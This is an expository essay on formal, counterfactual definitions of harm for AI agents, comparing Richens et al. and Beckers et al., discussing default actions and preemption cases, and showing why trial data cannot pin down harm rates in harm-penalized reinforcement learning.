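In one example, two new drugs, B and C, each have a survival rate of 80%, and half of all patients would survive untreated. Drug C kills patients at the same rate whether or not they would have survived untreated, so its expected harm is 0.1. If everyone drug B kills would have lived untreated, its expected harm is 0.2, and an agent choosing between the drugs should prefer C. If everyone it kills would have died anyway, its expected harm is 0, and the agent should prefer B.

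Records of treatments and outcomes look the same in both worlds, with 50% of untreated patients surviving and 80% of patients on either drug. Any factual objective therefore gives each drug the same score in both worlds. An objective that scores B higher is strictly harmful in the first world, one that scores C higher is strictly harmful in the second, and one that scores them equally permits the wrong choice in both. Retraining doesn't help, because new data would show the same survival rates.

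The theorem as worded has an exception. If a designer gives the default action the highest score whatever happens, an agent trained on this objective will always take the default, which does no harm by definition. The proof excludes this case by restricting the agent's options so that it cannot simply choose the default. The exception has little practical use, since the agent would never help anyone beyond what the default already achieves, but it shows that the theorem applies to agents that must sometimes choose among other actions.

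The proof also relies on exact ties. If drug B had a survival rate of 81%, it would not count as strictly harmful in the first world, because C would no longer match its expected utility. But B's harm in that world would be 0.19, so any agent with λ above about 0.11 should still prefer C. A factual objective would still give B the same value in that world as in one where B harms nobody.

Some objectives that include counterfactual outcomes fail in the same way. A judge might want to penalize detaining a defendant who would have committed no crime if released. Koch and Imai (2025), in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*, show that data from a well-run trial are enough to compare policies on this kind of objective. They prove that, in general, such data are enough exactly when the objective is equivalent to a sum of terms that each involve the outcome of only one option.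 With two options, an objective of this form always ranks policies the same way as some factual objective, but with three or more it can rank them in ways that no factual objective can. It still gives drugs B and C the same scores in both worlds, because it does not depend on whether the patients whom B kills are the ones who would have lived.

### Recording the cause of death

If the hospital records each patient's cause of death, a penalty on deaths from allergic reactions would lead the agent to choose treatment 1 without any counterfactual reasoning. The penalty would apply to all 20 allergic deaths per 100 patients, including the ten patients who would have died of the disease anyway. Many people would think it right to count those ten, since the drug did kill them. This is one of the preemption cases in which comparing outcomes with a default action can give the wrong answer.

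The theorem still applies because the cause of death is another part of the outcome y. If allergic reactions start to kill mostly robust patients, or mostly non-robust ones, the harm changes while the recorded causes of death stay the same.

More detailed records solve the problem when they show what would have happened under the default. If a blood test identified robust patients before treatment, the hospital would know who needed a drug at all. In Alice's case, the stock price already shows what her investment would have earned if the assistant had left it alone, so subtraction gives the harm and the objective counts as factual. If the assistant's trades become large enough to move the price, the subtraction is no longer accurate and the designer would need a model of how the market responds.

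### A causal model inside the reward

A designer could also write a reward program that contains a causal model and calculates the harm after each action. In the treatment example, the program would subtract 0.5λ for each death on treatment 2 and nothing for deaths on treatment 1.

If the model never changes, this reward is a factual objective. It depends only on the action, the circumstances and the outcome, so a designer could replace the program with a table of penalties. If the pattern of allergies changed, the right penalty for a death on treatment 2 might become λ or 0, but the program would still subtract 0.5λ.

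If the model is updated to match the new world, the objective is counterfactual and the fourth theorem no longer applies. The program then needs a way to detect that the world has changed. Data on treatments and outcomes are identical in the two worlds, so it needs other information, such as a biological explanation of who is allergic and why. The theorem is therefore an argument for using causal models, but equally a reason for caution about learning them from outcomes. Richens and colleagues suggest using an upper limit on harm when the true model is unknown, which raises the question of how much the data can establish.

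### How likely the changes are

The theorem shows that a damaging change exists for every factual objective, but not how common or how large such changes are. The proof requires a change that affects which patients a treatment kills but not how many. Many real changes, such as a new strain of a disease, would also alter survival rates, and retraining could then correct at least some of the agent's mistakes.

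Richens and colleagues give an example based on aripiprazole. They add random variation to their model so that outcomes vary widely among untreated patients and less among patients on higher doses. They state that a risk-averse agent would then choose a dose that is both less effective and more harmful than the most effective one, but under their equation that dose is less harmful. They write the extra variation as a separate random term, and lowering the dose from 19.3 to 17.3 mg then reduces expected harm from about 0.88 to 0.63 points. If a single random term instead accounts for both the old variation and the new, the same reduction raises expected harm from about 0.10 to 0.14 points. The two models predict the same range of outcomes at every dose, so no trial that gives each patient one dose could show which is right.

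A designer can face this problem before deploying the agent, without any change in the world. The same records may fit both a model in which a drug harms nobody and one in which it harms one patient in five. This ambiguity is more likely to matter when individuals differ greatly. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that an action with better average results can still harm a large share of people if its effects vary enough between them. Richens and colleagues describe such variation as common in psychiatry and in medicine generally.

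### Agents trained on human feedback

Developers often train agents on human ratings instead of a hand-written reward. Typically, a reward model learns to predict the ratings, and the agent then maximizes the predicted ratings. The trained reward model is a factual objective if it scores only actions, circumstances and outcomes. Richens and colleagues imagine a health assistant trained with feedback from Alice and her doctors, who mark down treatments that seem harmful compared with standard care. The assistant may behave well at first, but by their theorem there is some change in how outcomes arise that would make it choose needlessly harmful treatments.

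Raters, however, can reason counterfactually. A doctor who knows that an allergy has become common among robust patients can rate the drug lower even if its survival rate has not changed. Collecting new ratings after a change therefore relaxes the premise that J is fixed. How much this helps depends on what the raters know about causes, since raters who see only the outcomes have no more information than the agent.

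A capable agent might also learn its own causal model and recognize harm that its reward model misses. This knowledge will not change its behavior if it perfectly maximizes the reward model's score. Real training is imperfect, so an agent might become averse to harm that its reward does not penalize, but an observer would find this hard to confirm. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) proves that an observer can use an agent's behavior to estimate, within bounds but not exactly, how much harm the agent believes a decision would do.

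## Which default to compare with: preemption, omission and preventing worse

If the default is no treatment, half of the allergic deaths on treatment 2 do not count as harm, even though the drug caused them.

Philosophers have collected many such counterexamples to the comparative account. Beckers and colleagues report that the philosopher Ben Bradley considers preemption and omission especially serious problems. In cases of omission, the account fails to distinguish harming someone from merely not benefiting them. A third problem, preventing worse, concerns acts that hurt someone but spare them a greater injury. Two groups of researchers have tried to solve all three problems with causal models, but they disagree about how.

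### Two ways to repair the comparison

Richens and colleagues keep the default action but let the modeller choose which of its effects to count by selecting arrows in the causal graph. The program then replaces the agent's action with the default and passes the change along only those arrows, using the values that actually occurred for all the others. The resulting loss of utility is the path-specific harm. If an action affects someone both directly and through another event, the direct harm ignores the second route, while the total harm includes every route and equals the harm given by the ordinary formula.

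Beckers and colleagues replace the default action with a default utility d, a level of well-being below which an outcome can count as harm. Suppose action x led to outcome o, and u(o) is the utility of that outcome to the person affected. The action harms the person if:

- H1: u(o) < d.
- H2: there is an alternative action x′ and an outcome o′ such that x rather than x′ caused o rather than o′, and u(o) < u(o′).

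"Caused" has the contrastive sense of the modified Halpern–Pearl definition, so the test can hold other variables at their actual values. The action does strict harm if the same alternative also satisfies a third condition:

- H3: u(o) ≤ u(o″), where o″ is the outcome that x′ would have produced with nothing held fixed.

The outcome o′ in H2 may be one that could never have come about, because the test holds part of the situation fixed. H3 uses the outcome that the alternative action would really have produced. When an action does harm but not strict harm, the alternative would have left the person even worse off.

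H1 is not enough without H2. Suppose an operation can only temporarily relieve an incurable disease. The patient's utility stays below that of good health, so under H1 alone a successful operation would count as harm. H2 rules this out because no alternative would have left the patient better off. H2 also covers every available alternative, not just the most likely one. If the Joker sprays tear gas in one of Batman's eyes and would otherwise have sprayed both, he still harms Batman, because the Joker could have left him alone.

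### Withholding a benefit

Alice considers giving Bob a set of golf clubs but decides to keep them. Bob would have been better off with the clubs, but few people would say that Alice harmed him. For Richens and colleagues, the default action is to keep the clubs, which is what Alice does, so the harm is zero. For Beckers and colleagues, the default utility is Bob's utility without the clubs. H2 holds, because Alice's decision caused him to go without them, but H1 fails.

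Both groups change the verdict by changing the default. If Alice is a clerk in a golf shop and Bob has already paid, the default action is to hand over the clubs. If she is a professional golfer who has bought clubs for Bob, her caddie, at the start of every season, the default utility is Bob's utility when he has clubs. Under either default, Alice harms Bob by keeping the clubs.

The same problem arises when a customer leaves no tip. Beckers and colleagues count this as harming a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in European countries where nobody expects one. The causal model and the utilities can be identical in both places, so the default utility alone accounts for the different verdicts.

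### A robbery that forestalls another

Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them. Bob would have lost them either way, so the total harm is zero. Let A be 1 if Alice steals the clubs and E be 1 if Eve does. Eve steals them only if Alice doesn't, so E = 1 − A, and Bob keeps them only if A and E are both 0. Richens and colleagues leave out the arrow from A to E. Setting A to 0 then leaves E at its actual value of 0, so Bob keeps his clubs and the direct harm is 1.

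Beckers and colleagues reach the same verdict by holding E at 0 when they test H2. The theft is also strict harm, because Bob would have been exactly as badly off without it and H3 permits ties.

Preemption is a practical problem for any machine that chooses actions by their expected results. Beckers and colleagues imagine a military drone that has found two camps, one of refugees and one of rebels who are about to kill all the refugees, but cannot tell which is which. If the drone considers only the refugees' expected utility, it should bomb one of the camps, because the refugees will die anyway if it does nothing. If it hit the refugees, the total harm would be zero.

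### Preventing something worse

Richens and colleagues describe two stories with the same causal model. In one, Eve is about to steal the $2 in Bob's pocket, but Alice steals $1 first, which prevents Eve from robbing him. In the other, Eve is about to torture Bob to death. Alice is too far away to stop her and has a clear shot only at Bob, so she shoots him and he dies painlessly. Intuitively, Alice harms Bob in the first story but not in the second.

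In both stories, Bob's outcome is 2 if nobody acts, 1 if Alice acts and 0 if Eve acts. The direct harm of Alice's action is 1 and the total harm is 0. Richens and colleagues use the direct harm for the theft and the total harm for the shooting, because Alice fired to prevent the torture. The causal model does not include her intention, so a program that had only the model could not determine which measure to use.

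Beckers and colleagues' conditions do not distinguish the two stories either. If the default is the utility of an unharmed Bob, the theft and the shooting are both harm but not strict harm. A modeller could lower the default in the second story to the utility of a painless death, and H1 would then fail. Beckers and colleagues suggest treating euthanasia this way. When people disagree about whether a doctor harms a patient in great pain by ending the patient's life, they are disagreeing about the default.

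The self-driving car that steers into a safety fence to avoid a stationary car has this structure too. The driver's utility is 1 if unhurt, 0.5 after hitting the fence and 0 after hitting the stationary car. In the manufacturer's model, the car can only stay on course or hit the fence. If we hold fixed that it did not hit the stationary car, staying on course would have left the driver unhurt, so hitting the fence counts as harm. It is not strict harm, because staying on course would have led to the worse crash if we don't hold that fact fixed. The manufacturer can argue that the harm was justified, since staying on course would have been strictly harmful.

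The driver's model includes the option of alerting him. Alerting him would have led to a utility of 1, so hitting the fence counts as strict harm in this model.

In the table, the default action is to keep the clubs, leave Bob alone or stay on course, depending on the row, except in the last row, where it is to alert the driver. The default utility is Bob's utility without clubs in the first row and an unharmed person's utility in the others.

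| Case | Intuition | Total harm | Direct harm | Harm (H1 and H2) | Strict harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clubs not given | no harm | 0 | 0 | no | no |
| Robbery before another robbery | harm | 0 | 1 | yes | yes |
| Lesser theft | harm | 0 | 1 | yes | no |
| Mercy killing | no harm | 0 | 1 | yes | no |
| Car with two options | disputed | 0 | 0.5 | yes | no |
| Car that could alert the driver | disputed | 0.5 | 0.5 | yes | yes |

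No measure matches intuition in all of the first four rows. Total harm misses both thefts, strict harm misses the lesser theft, and the other two measures miss the mercy killing.

### The dispute over default actions and paths

Beckers and colleagues object that a default action can never count as harmful. Suppose a doctor prescribes a standard, reliable drug and the patient has a rare allergic reaction far worse than the original illness. If prescribing that drug is the default, the formula compares the prescription with itself and the harm is zero. A default utility avoids this problem because it need not equal the utility of any particular action.

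Richens and colleagues reply that the default is only the baseline for a particular question. A drug trial also measures effects against a baseline, since no treatment has any effect relative to itself. In their terms, whether the drug harmed the patient and whether the doctor's negligence harmed the patient are two "harm queries", each with its own baseline and answer.

In the later journal version of their paper, Beckers and colleagues answer that this leaves open which actions may serve as the default, and that a default has little purpose if any action can be chosen. Richens and colleagues set out to determine whether an agent's action caused harm, but their answer now depends on a baseline that someone else must supply.

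The choice of paths raises a similar objection. A modeller can choose paths that reproduce what Beckers and colleagues achieve by holding variables fixed, but the method does not limit the choice, so a modeller can also choose paths that give a preferred verdict. Richens and colleagues point out that researchers who measure the effects of treatments along particular paths also choose those paths themselves. This defence is reasonable for a tool for answering questions, but weaker for an agent's training objective, where the designer's choice of paths determines what the agent learns to avoid.

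### The dispute over the rival definition

Beckers and colleagues leave no such choice to the modeller, because H2 is satisfied if holding any set of variables fixed reveals a better outcome. Richens and colleagues argue that this finds harm where there is none. In their example, a soldier is drowning and an officer decides not to swim out to him. One enemy sharpshooter will shoot if the officer attempts a rescue, and another will shoot if he doesn't. The second sharpshooter kills the soldier. The officer could not have saved him. But if we hold fixed that the first sharpshooter did not fire, a rescue would have succeeded, so the officer's decision counts as harm.

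Restricting the definition to strict harm does not help, although Richens and colleagues suggest that strict harm does not depend on what is held fixed. The soldier dies either way, and H3 permits ties. Beckers and colleagues give a similar case in which someone must choose which of two children will live. If we hold fixed that the chosen child lives, switching the choice would have saved both, so either choice counts as strict harm.

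Beckers and colleagues acknowledge the underlying difficulty with an example. An officer can order two soldiers to shoot, but one is a spy who will do the opposite of whatever the officer orders, so the victim dies either way. Saying that the officer caused the death sounds right if he gave the order and much less plausible if he didn't, although the causal structure is the same. They regard this as an unsolved problem for theories of causation in general. They note that a common remedy is to add normative considerations, but they set the problem aside.

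Two further examples concern what harm means. In one, Eve plans to rob Bob but would be too afraid to if he had a golf club. Alice, who owes Bob nothing, does not give him her clubs, and Eve robs him. If the default is the utility Bob would have if he were not robbed, Alice's decision harmed him. Richens and colleagues consider this a mistake, because she only failed to benefit him. In the other, Bob has $1, Alice steals $K from him by hacking his credit card, and Eve takes pity on him and gives him $K. Bob ends up with $1, so with a default of $1 the theft did no harm. To count the theft at its full value, the default would have to be at least $(1 + K), which is more than Bob had to begin with.

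Beckers and colleagues accept both verdicts. They argue that Alice's decision to keep her clubs caused the robbery, but that she need not be to blame for it. They consider harm morally neutral, since a forest fire can also harm people, and think that anyone who insists the reimbursed theft was harmful has something closer to blame in mind.

This defence makes their definition less suitable as a penalty. An agent trained to avoid harm in this neutral sense would have a reason to give away its golf clubs, and no reason to avoid stealing from someone whom a third party will repay. A designer would need to add a theory of blame or obligation to prevent this.

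The last complaint is about computation, since H2 requires a search over alternative actions and over sets of variables to hold fixed. Richens and colleagues write that this rules out models with continuous variables, including their model of aripiprazole, where both the dose and the symptom score are continuous. This overstates the problem for that model, which has no variable between the dose and the symptoms to hold fixed. A program would only have to find each patient's best dose, which it could approximate by trying doses at small intervals. The complaint is more serious for models with many intermediate variables, which Beckers and colleagues propose simplifying until only a few variables remain.

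### From a verdict to an amount

*Quantifying Harm*, which Beckers, Chockler and Halpern also wrote, turns their definition into a number:

harm = max(0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o))

When several alternatives satisfy the causal condition, the harm is the largest value that any of them gives. Suppose a restaurant bill is $100, the waiter's utility is the tip in dollars divided by 100, and the default is a 20% tip, which gives a utility of 0.2. A customer who has only $5 and leaves all of it does no harm. If she leaves $1 instead, the harm is 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04. If she has $30, any tip of $20 or more does no harm, although the waiter would prefer $30.

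*Quantifying Harm* takes a cure as the default utility for the two treatments with equal survival rates. It finds that treatment 1 harms 16% of patients and treatment 2 harms 20%, instead of 0% and 10%. All 20 deaths per 100 patients on treatment 2 count as harm, because the drug killed those patients before the disease could. Of the 20 deaths per 100 patients on treatment 1, 16 count because treatment 2 would have saved those patients.

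Richens and colleagues object that doctors would call treatment 1 less effective for those 16 patients, not harmful to them. Medicine usually measures a drug's harms against a control group, not against the best possible choice for each individual. *Quantifying Harm* counters that if no treatment is the default, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody. Under that paper's own definition, and with the same independent traits, leaving everyone untreated would harm 46% of patients, because at least one of the drugs would have saved them. But the harm-penalized utility that Richens and colleagues propose counts survival as well as harm, and it ranks no treatment above treatment 2 only if λ is above 3.

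The paper also uses separate defaults for harm and benefit. If guests at a child's birthday party normally bring a gift worth $15 to $20, a cheaper gift is a harm, a more expensive one is a benefit, and anything in between is neither. With separate defaults, benefit minus harm no longer equals the difference in utility, unlike in the first theorem of Richens and colleagues.

### Adding up harm across people

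The simplest way to judge a policy is to multiply each person's possible harm by its probability and add up the results. *Quantifying Harm* argues that this can conflict with what people accept. In one example, a car driving at the speed limit has a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal crash on each trip, and driving at 80% of the limit halves the risk. A quick trip has a utility of 1, a slower one 0.9 and death −1,000,000. With a default of 1, the expected harm is about 0.5 at the limit and about 0.1 at the slower speed. Yet most people drive at the limit and want their driverless cars to do the same.

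The paper therefore allows a weighting function w to replace each probability with the importance people give it:

weighted expected harm = Σ w(probability of context) × harm in that context

If w treats a one-in-two-million risk as zero, driving at the limit has no weighted harm and becomes the better policy. But people also overweight small risks. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, and deaths rose significantly. A designer who copies people's weights will copy such mistakes. *Quantifying Harm* leaves it to policymakers to balance how people weigh risks against how they should weigh them.

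Weighting also offers an answer to a puzzle from the philosopher Alastair Norcross. One premature death seems a greater harm than five million moderate headaches. The headaches seem a greater harm than exposing five million people to a one-in-a-million risk of death, because people readily take that risk when they drive to buy headache pills. But the same risk seems a greater harm than one death when it comes from poisonous gas released in a city. *Quantifying Harm* argues that these judgments only seem circular, because people give the two equal probabilities different weights. They treat the familiar risk of driving as almost zero and exaggerate the unfamiliar risk of gas.

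A simple sum also doesn't account for who is harmed. A policy that harms 1,000 people out of 100,000 seems worse if they all belong to one poor minority than if they are chosen by chance. *Quantifying Harm* adds a fixed penalty α whenever the average harm to a group on a predefined list exceeds the average for everyone by more than β. The list can include very small groups, so the penalty can apply to a policy that is certain to harm one named person but not to a lottery that gives everyone an equal risk. Without the penalty, weighting could wrongly favour the certain harm, because if w exaggerates small probabilities, the lottery's many small risks add up to more than one certain harm. If every available policy triggers the penalty, it cancels out and the comparison depends only on the sum.

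In the forced organ donation example from *Quantifying Harm*, who is harmed depends on the default. A hospital could save five dying patients by killing Billy, a healthy passer-by, for his organs. The paper takes the default to be that everyone continues in their current state of health, and concludes that taking the organs harms Billy while leaving him alone harms nobody. Under the paper's definition of harm, leaving Billy alone harms nobody only if the default for the five patients is to die. If their default is to stay alive in their present condition, sparing Billy harms all five, because their deaths are worse than the default and the transplants would have prevented them.

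However, if death is the default, the hospital also does no harm when it refuses the patients organs that a donor freely left to them. To get both cases right, the modeller has to decide that the patients have a claim to the donated organs but not to Billy's.

### Where the default comes from

Neither group offers a general method for choosing a default. Richens and colleagues say that Alice does no harm by keeping her golf clubs because she has no ethical obligation to give them away. In this example, her obligations determine the default, which in turn determines whether she does harm. A designer who wanted to use the definition to work out what an agent owes people would already need to know that to choose the default.

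Beckers and colleagues rely more on what people can expect. Expectations can be matters of fact, such as the usual tip in a given country, but they can also be disputed. In one of their examples, a hospital uses software that detects brain tumours more accurately than doctors do. The software misses a tumour that a doctor would probably have found, and the patient dies. The family compares this outcome with what would have happened under a human doctor. The hospital says that using the software was the best policy, and that only outcomes possible under that policy are relevant. In another example, Veronica pulls Betty from a river and accidentally breaks her arm. Even if a gentler rescue was possible, whether Veronica harmed Betty depends on whether the default is a safe rescue or drowning.

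The choice of default can greatly change what an agent does. *Quantifying Harm* describes a patient whose medication keeps their utility at 0.5. Surgery would raise it to 1 with probability 1 − p and kill the patient with probability p. If the default utility is 1, the medication has an expected harm of 0.5 and surgery an expected harm of p, so an agent that minimises harm operates whenever p is below 0.5. If the default utility is 0.5, because the patient has got used to the medication, continuing it does no harm, and the agent does not operate even if the risk of death is one in a million.

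Much of the moral judgement that a definition of harm might seem to supply therefore comes from the choice of default. Beckers and colleagues call this flexibility a feature, because it makes people state what they disagree about. That is useful when two parties argue over an accident, but an agent in training needs the default in advance for every situation it might meet.

### Whether to give up on harm

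Norcross draws a more radical conclusion from the need for a baseline. *Some Acts Really Harm* (2025) quotes his claim that there is no fundamental moral fact of the form "act A harms person X". The fundamental facts are comparative, such as that one act leaves someone worse off than another would have. On this contextualist view, the context of a conversation settles which comparison "harm" refers to. *Some Acts Really Harm* replies that people who want to avoid harming others, and courts that hear injury cases, need a definite answer about each act. Another objection is that contextualism would let someone deny that an act was a harming while insisting that it was true to call it one the day before. In *Harm, Context, Blame, and Significance* (2025), Norcross accepts that some implications of contextualism are strange, but not that they are too strange to believe.

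Bradley would drop the concept of harm altogether. Beckers and colleagues quote him calling it a "Frankensteinian jumble" and recommending that it be replaced with better-behaved notions. *A Simple Analysis of Harm* agrees that both the comparative account and its main rival, which defines harming as causing a bad state, face seemingly lethal counterexamples. It also reports Bradley's view that harm should "go the way of phlogiston", the substance chemists once believed burning things released.

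Others have looked for a better baseline. Daniel Immerman's "worse than nothing" account compares what happened with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing to the victim. This gives the right answer about the Joker, who would otherwise have sprayed both of Batman's eyes. It seems to help less with the two thieves, since Eve would still have robbed Bob if Alice had done nothing to him. Risberg and Johansson (2025), in *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm*, argue that the account fails when an agent does several things at once. *What it means for an event to harm* combines a historical baseline with a causal account, and relies on common-sense judgements about causes to avoid depending on any one theory of causation. That may suit a philosophical argument, but a program needs explicit causal relations.

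*Doing Away with Skepticism about Harm* (2025) responds to Bradley and points to the many ethical theories and arguments that rely on the concept of harm. The law relies on it too. Beckers and colleagues counted more than 25 uses of "harm" or "harmful" in the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act.

A designer could follow Bradley's advice and still use most of the mathematics from Richens and colleagues. Their formula measures how much worse off an action leaves someone than a stated alternative would have, whether or not anyone calls the result harm. The designer would still have to choose the alternative and explain why the agent should be penalized for falling short of it.

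## Whether harm can be measured from data

A designer who has chosen a default action still has to find out how people would have fared under it. Nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a drug, so researchers compare groups. If they assign the drug at random, the untreated group's survival rate shows what the treated group's rate would have been without it. But a randomized trial does not show how many of the patients who died on the drug would have lived without it.

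### What a perfect trial leaves open

Suppose a trial large enough to rule out sampling error finds that 50% of patients survive untreated and 80% survive on a drug, the rates that Richens and colleagues use for their two treatments. Some patients would survive either way and some would die either way. The drug saves some of the others and harms the rest, who would have lived without it. Per 100 patients, the trial establishes two facts:

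survive either way + harmed = 50

survive either way + saved = 80

Subtracting one from the other shows that the drug saves 30 more patients per 100 than it harms. Harmed patients die on the drug, and only 20 in 100 patients do, so it harms at most 20. The trial results don't rule out that it harms none. All three columns below fit those results.

| Patients per 100 | Least harm | In between | Most harm |
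|---|---|---|---|
| Survive either way | 50 | 40 | 30 |
| Saved by the drug | 30 | 40 | 50 |
| Harmed by the drug | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Die either way | 20 | 10 | 0 |

In general, if a share p₀ of people do well under the default and p₁ under the action, then

max(0, p₀ − p₁) ≤ share harmed ≤ min(p₀, 1 − p₁).

Enrolling more patients would not narrow this range. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, proves that data determine the share harmed only in degenerate cases, where the outcome of one of the two options is certain for practically every type of person the data distinguish. The same problem affects companies that test changes to a website. If the old and new versions each have a 50% click rate, the change may have affected nobody, or it may have led half the users to click and the other half to stop clicking.

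### Better records

Information about individuals can narrow the range of possible harm. Suppose a blood test divides the patients into two equal groups. In group A, 90% survive untreated and 80% survive on the drug. In group B, 10% survive untreated and 80% survive on the drug. The overall rates are still 50% and 80%. The drug must harm at least 10% of group A, because it lowers survival there by 10 percentage points, and it can harm at most 20%. In group B, it harms between 0 and 10%. Across both groups, it therefore harms between 5% and 15% of patients, instead of between 0 and 20%.

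A doctor with this test would treat only group B, which raises survival to 85%, but up to 10% of all patients might still have done better on the option they did not get. Kallus proves that when each group gets the option with the better average outcome, the data can never show that anyone would have done better on the other option, and can rarely rule it out.

Kallus applied these bounds to a French experiment that offered unemployed people standard benefits, public counseling or private counseling, and recorded who found work within six months. Moving everyone from private to public counseling would have slightly raised the employment rate. The results were consistent with this change harming nobody until the analysis included information about individuals, which raised the lower bound on harm above zero, even after allowing for sampling error. The change would therefore have left some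 people unemployed who would have found work with private counseling, although the analysis could not identify them.

### Assumptions that fix the number

To get a single number instead of a range, a designer has to assume something about how each person's two outcomes are related. The simplest assumption is monotonicity, meaning that the action never makes anyone worse off. In the drug example, the number harmed is then zero and the number saved is 30. This assumption is no use to a designer who wants to penalize harm, because it rules harm out.

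A more limited measure of harm can be useful. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) studies software that gives a person a shortlist of labels for an image and makes them choose from it. The shortlist can improve accuracy, but when it omits the right label, it harms anyone who would have chosen that label unaided.

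They assume that anyone who would find the right label alone will also find it with the list, if the list contains it. The harm rate is then the share of cases in which a person is right alone and the list omits the right label. A designer can calculate this from unaided answers before anyone uses the software. But no experiment can test the assumption, because the same person would have to answer both with and without the list in the same circumstances.

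A weaker assumption is that a list containing the right label never lowers the rate at which people find it. This assumption can be tested, but it gives only a range for the harm rate. The lower end is the harm rate under the stronger assumption. The upper end adds every case in which a person is wrong alone and the list contains the right label, since people fail with such a list no more often than they fail alone. Straitouri and colleagues report that the range is often wide.

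They tested the method on noisy photographs, using 32,431 unaided answers from 145 people and 194,407 answers from 2,751 people who had shortlists. Under the stronger assumption, every system that shortened the list did some harm, and the most accurate systems exceeded a 1% limit on harm.

### Replaying a sequence of decisions

For decisions that follow one another, Michael Oberst and David Sontag proposed the Gumbel-max model in 2019. Let pᵢ be the probability of outcome i under the action taken. The model draws a random number gᵢ for each possible outcome from the Gumbel distribution, and the outcome that occurs is the one with the largest value of

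log pᵢ + gᵢ.

This reproduces the correct probabilities. To replay a patient's history with a different treatment, a program applies Pearl's three-step procedure, treating the random numbers as the background variables. The replay changes the outcome from i to j only if the new treatment multiplies j's probability by a larger factor than i's.

With two outcomes, this rule amounts to monotonicity. The drug multiplies the probability of survival by 1.6 and the probability of death by 0.4, so in the model nobody who would have survived untreated dies on the drug. A designer who used a Gumbel-max model here would conclude that the drug harms no one, even if it does harm some patients.

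With three or more outcomes, the model can imply that a treatment harms some patients. Suppose untreated patients have a 20% chance of full recovery, a 60% chance of surviving with a disability and a 20% chance of dying, and the treatment changes these to 50%, 30% and 20%. The model implies that the treatment kills 4.6% of patients, all of whom would otherwise have survived with a disability, and leaves nobody else worse off. The probabilities alone are consistent with the treatment making anywhere from 0 to 40% of patients worse off.

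A simulator also gives a definite answer, because a designer can rerun it with the same random numbers and a different action. Agents can learn from such reruns, but the answers apply only to the simulator. Suppose one simulator draws a number between 0 and 1 for each patient, who survives untreated if the number is below 0.5 and survives on the drug if it is below 0.8. The drug then harms nobody. Suppose a second simulator uses the same rule for untreated patients, but patients on the drug survive if the number is above 0.2. The drug then harms the 20% of patients with numbers below 0.2, who would have survived untreated. Both simulators exactly match the trial's survival rates of 50% untreated and 80% on the drug.

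### Penalizing an estimated harm rate

*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026), by Jingyi Li, Peng Wu and Chengchun Shi, builds an estimate of harm into training. It opens with an example of four patients who each need two treatments in a row. Surgery both times gives the best total outcome, 30, but half of the operations leave a patient worse off than medication would have. Surgery followed by medication gives a total of 29 and cuts the harm rate to a quarter.

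For a person in state x, the harm rate of action a compared with a reference action a′ is the probability that a gives the worse outcome:

HR(x; a, a′) = P(Y(a) < Y(a′) | x)

The agent maximizes the sum, over all steps, of

R = Y − β × HR(x; a, a′),

where β sets the weight on harm. Unlike the penalty of Richens and colleagues, this one depends on how often people do worse and not on how much worse they do, although Li and colleagues also give a version based on the amount. They show that the penalty leads to the same policy as a suitably chosen limit on the total harm rate.

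Training has two stages and uses only existing records. In the first stage, a program estimates the average and spread of outcomes for each action in each state, calculates the harm rate and subtracts β times that rate from every recorded outcome. In the second stage, fitted Q-iteration, a standard algorithm, learns a policy from the adjusted records. It repeatedly fits a function that predicts the return from each state and action, using its previous predictions for the later steps. Since the harm penalty changes only the records, a designer could use a different learning algorithm in the second stage.

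The first stage needs to know how a person's two outcomes are related. Li and colleagues assume that the outcomes follow normal distributions with a correlation ρ. If ρ is high, people who do well on one treatment also tend to do well on the other. The harm rate is then

HR = Φ((r′ − r) / √(σ² + σ′² − 2ρσσ′)),

where r and σ are the average and standard deviation under the action, r′ and σ′ are those under the reference, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Records can supply every number in this formula except ρ, because nobody's record contains both outcomes.

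Suppose the action has an average outcome of 1, the reference has an average of 0, and both have a standard deviation of 1. For different values of ρ, the table shows the harm rate and the action's score when β = 5. The reference always scores 0.

| Assumed ρ | Harm rate | Score of the action |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 31% | −0.54 |
| 0 | 24% | −0.20 |
| 0.5 | 16% | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 1% | 0.94 |
| 1 | 0% | 1.00 |

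The agent rejects the action if the designer assumes a correlation of 0 and takes it if the designer assumes 0.5, although no data could show which assumption is right. The table understates the uncertainty because it assumes that the two outcomes are jointly normal. Under Kallus's bounds for outcomes measured on a scale, the same averages and spreads allow a harm rate of up to 62%.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that data cannot identify ρ. They recommend repeating the analysis over a plausible range of values to see whether the conclusions hold.

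### The simulations and the HIV data

Li and colleagues first tested the method in two simulated environments. These are the results for the simpler one, where the last column gives the average size of the harm:

| Weight on harm (β) | Discounted outcome | Average harm |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 2.304 | 0.126 |
| 0.1 | 2.264 | 0.070 |
| 0.3 | 2.060 | 0.047 |
| 0.5 | 1.712 | 0.043 |
| 0.9 | 0.981 | 0.043 |

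A small penalty nearly halved the harm and lowered the outcome by less than 2%. Raising β from 0.5 to 0.9 did not reduce harm further and left the agent doing worse than one that chose at random, which scored 1.548. (The paper's charts for this environment give β as 0.5, but the numbers behind them match the row for 0.1.) In the more complex environment, a β of 0.9 cut average harm from 0.096 to 0.035 and lowered the outcome from 3.780 to 3.380.

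The simulations set ρ to 1, and outcomes vary equally under both actions, so an action harms either everyone in a given state or no one. Ordinary averages are then enough to show which. This setup tests whether the agent responds sensibly to a known harm rate, but it avoids the main difficulty of finding harm that averages conceal.

The second test used 8,916 synthetic HIV patients with 60 monthly measurements each. The agent chose among four combinations of drugs, one of which served as the reference. An agent trained without a penalty had an average outcome of 6.06 and a harm rate of 26.8%. The treatments recorded in the data did worse on both measures, at 3.35 and 38.3%. With the penalty, the results were:

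| β | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.32, harm 12.2% | 5.32, harm 12.6% | 5.70, harm 13.0% |
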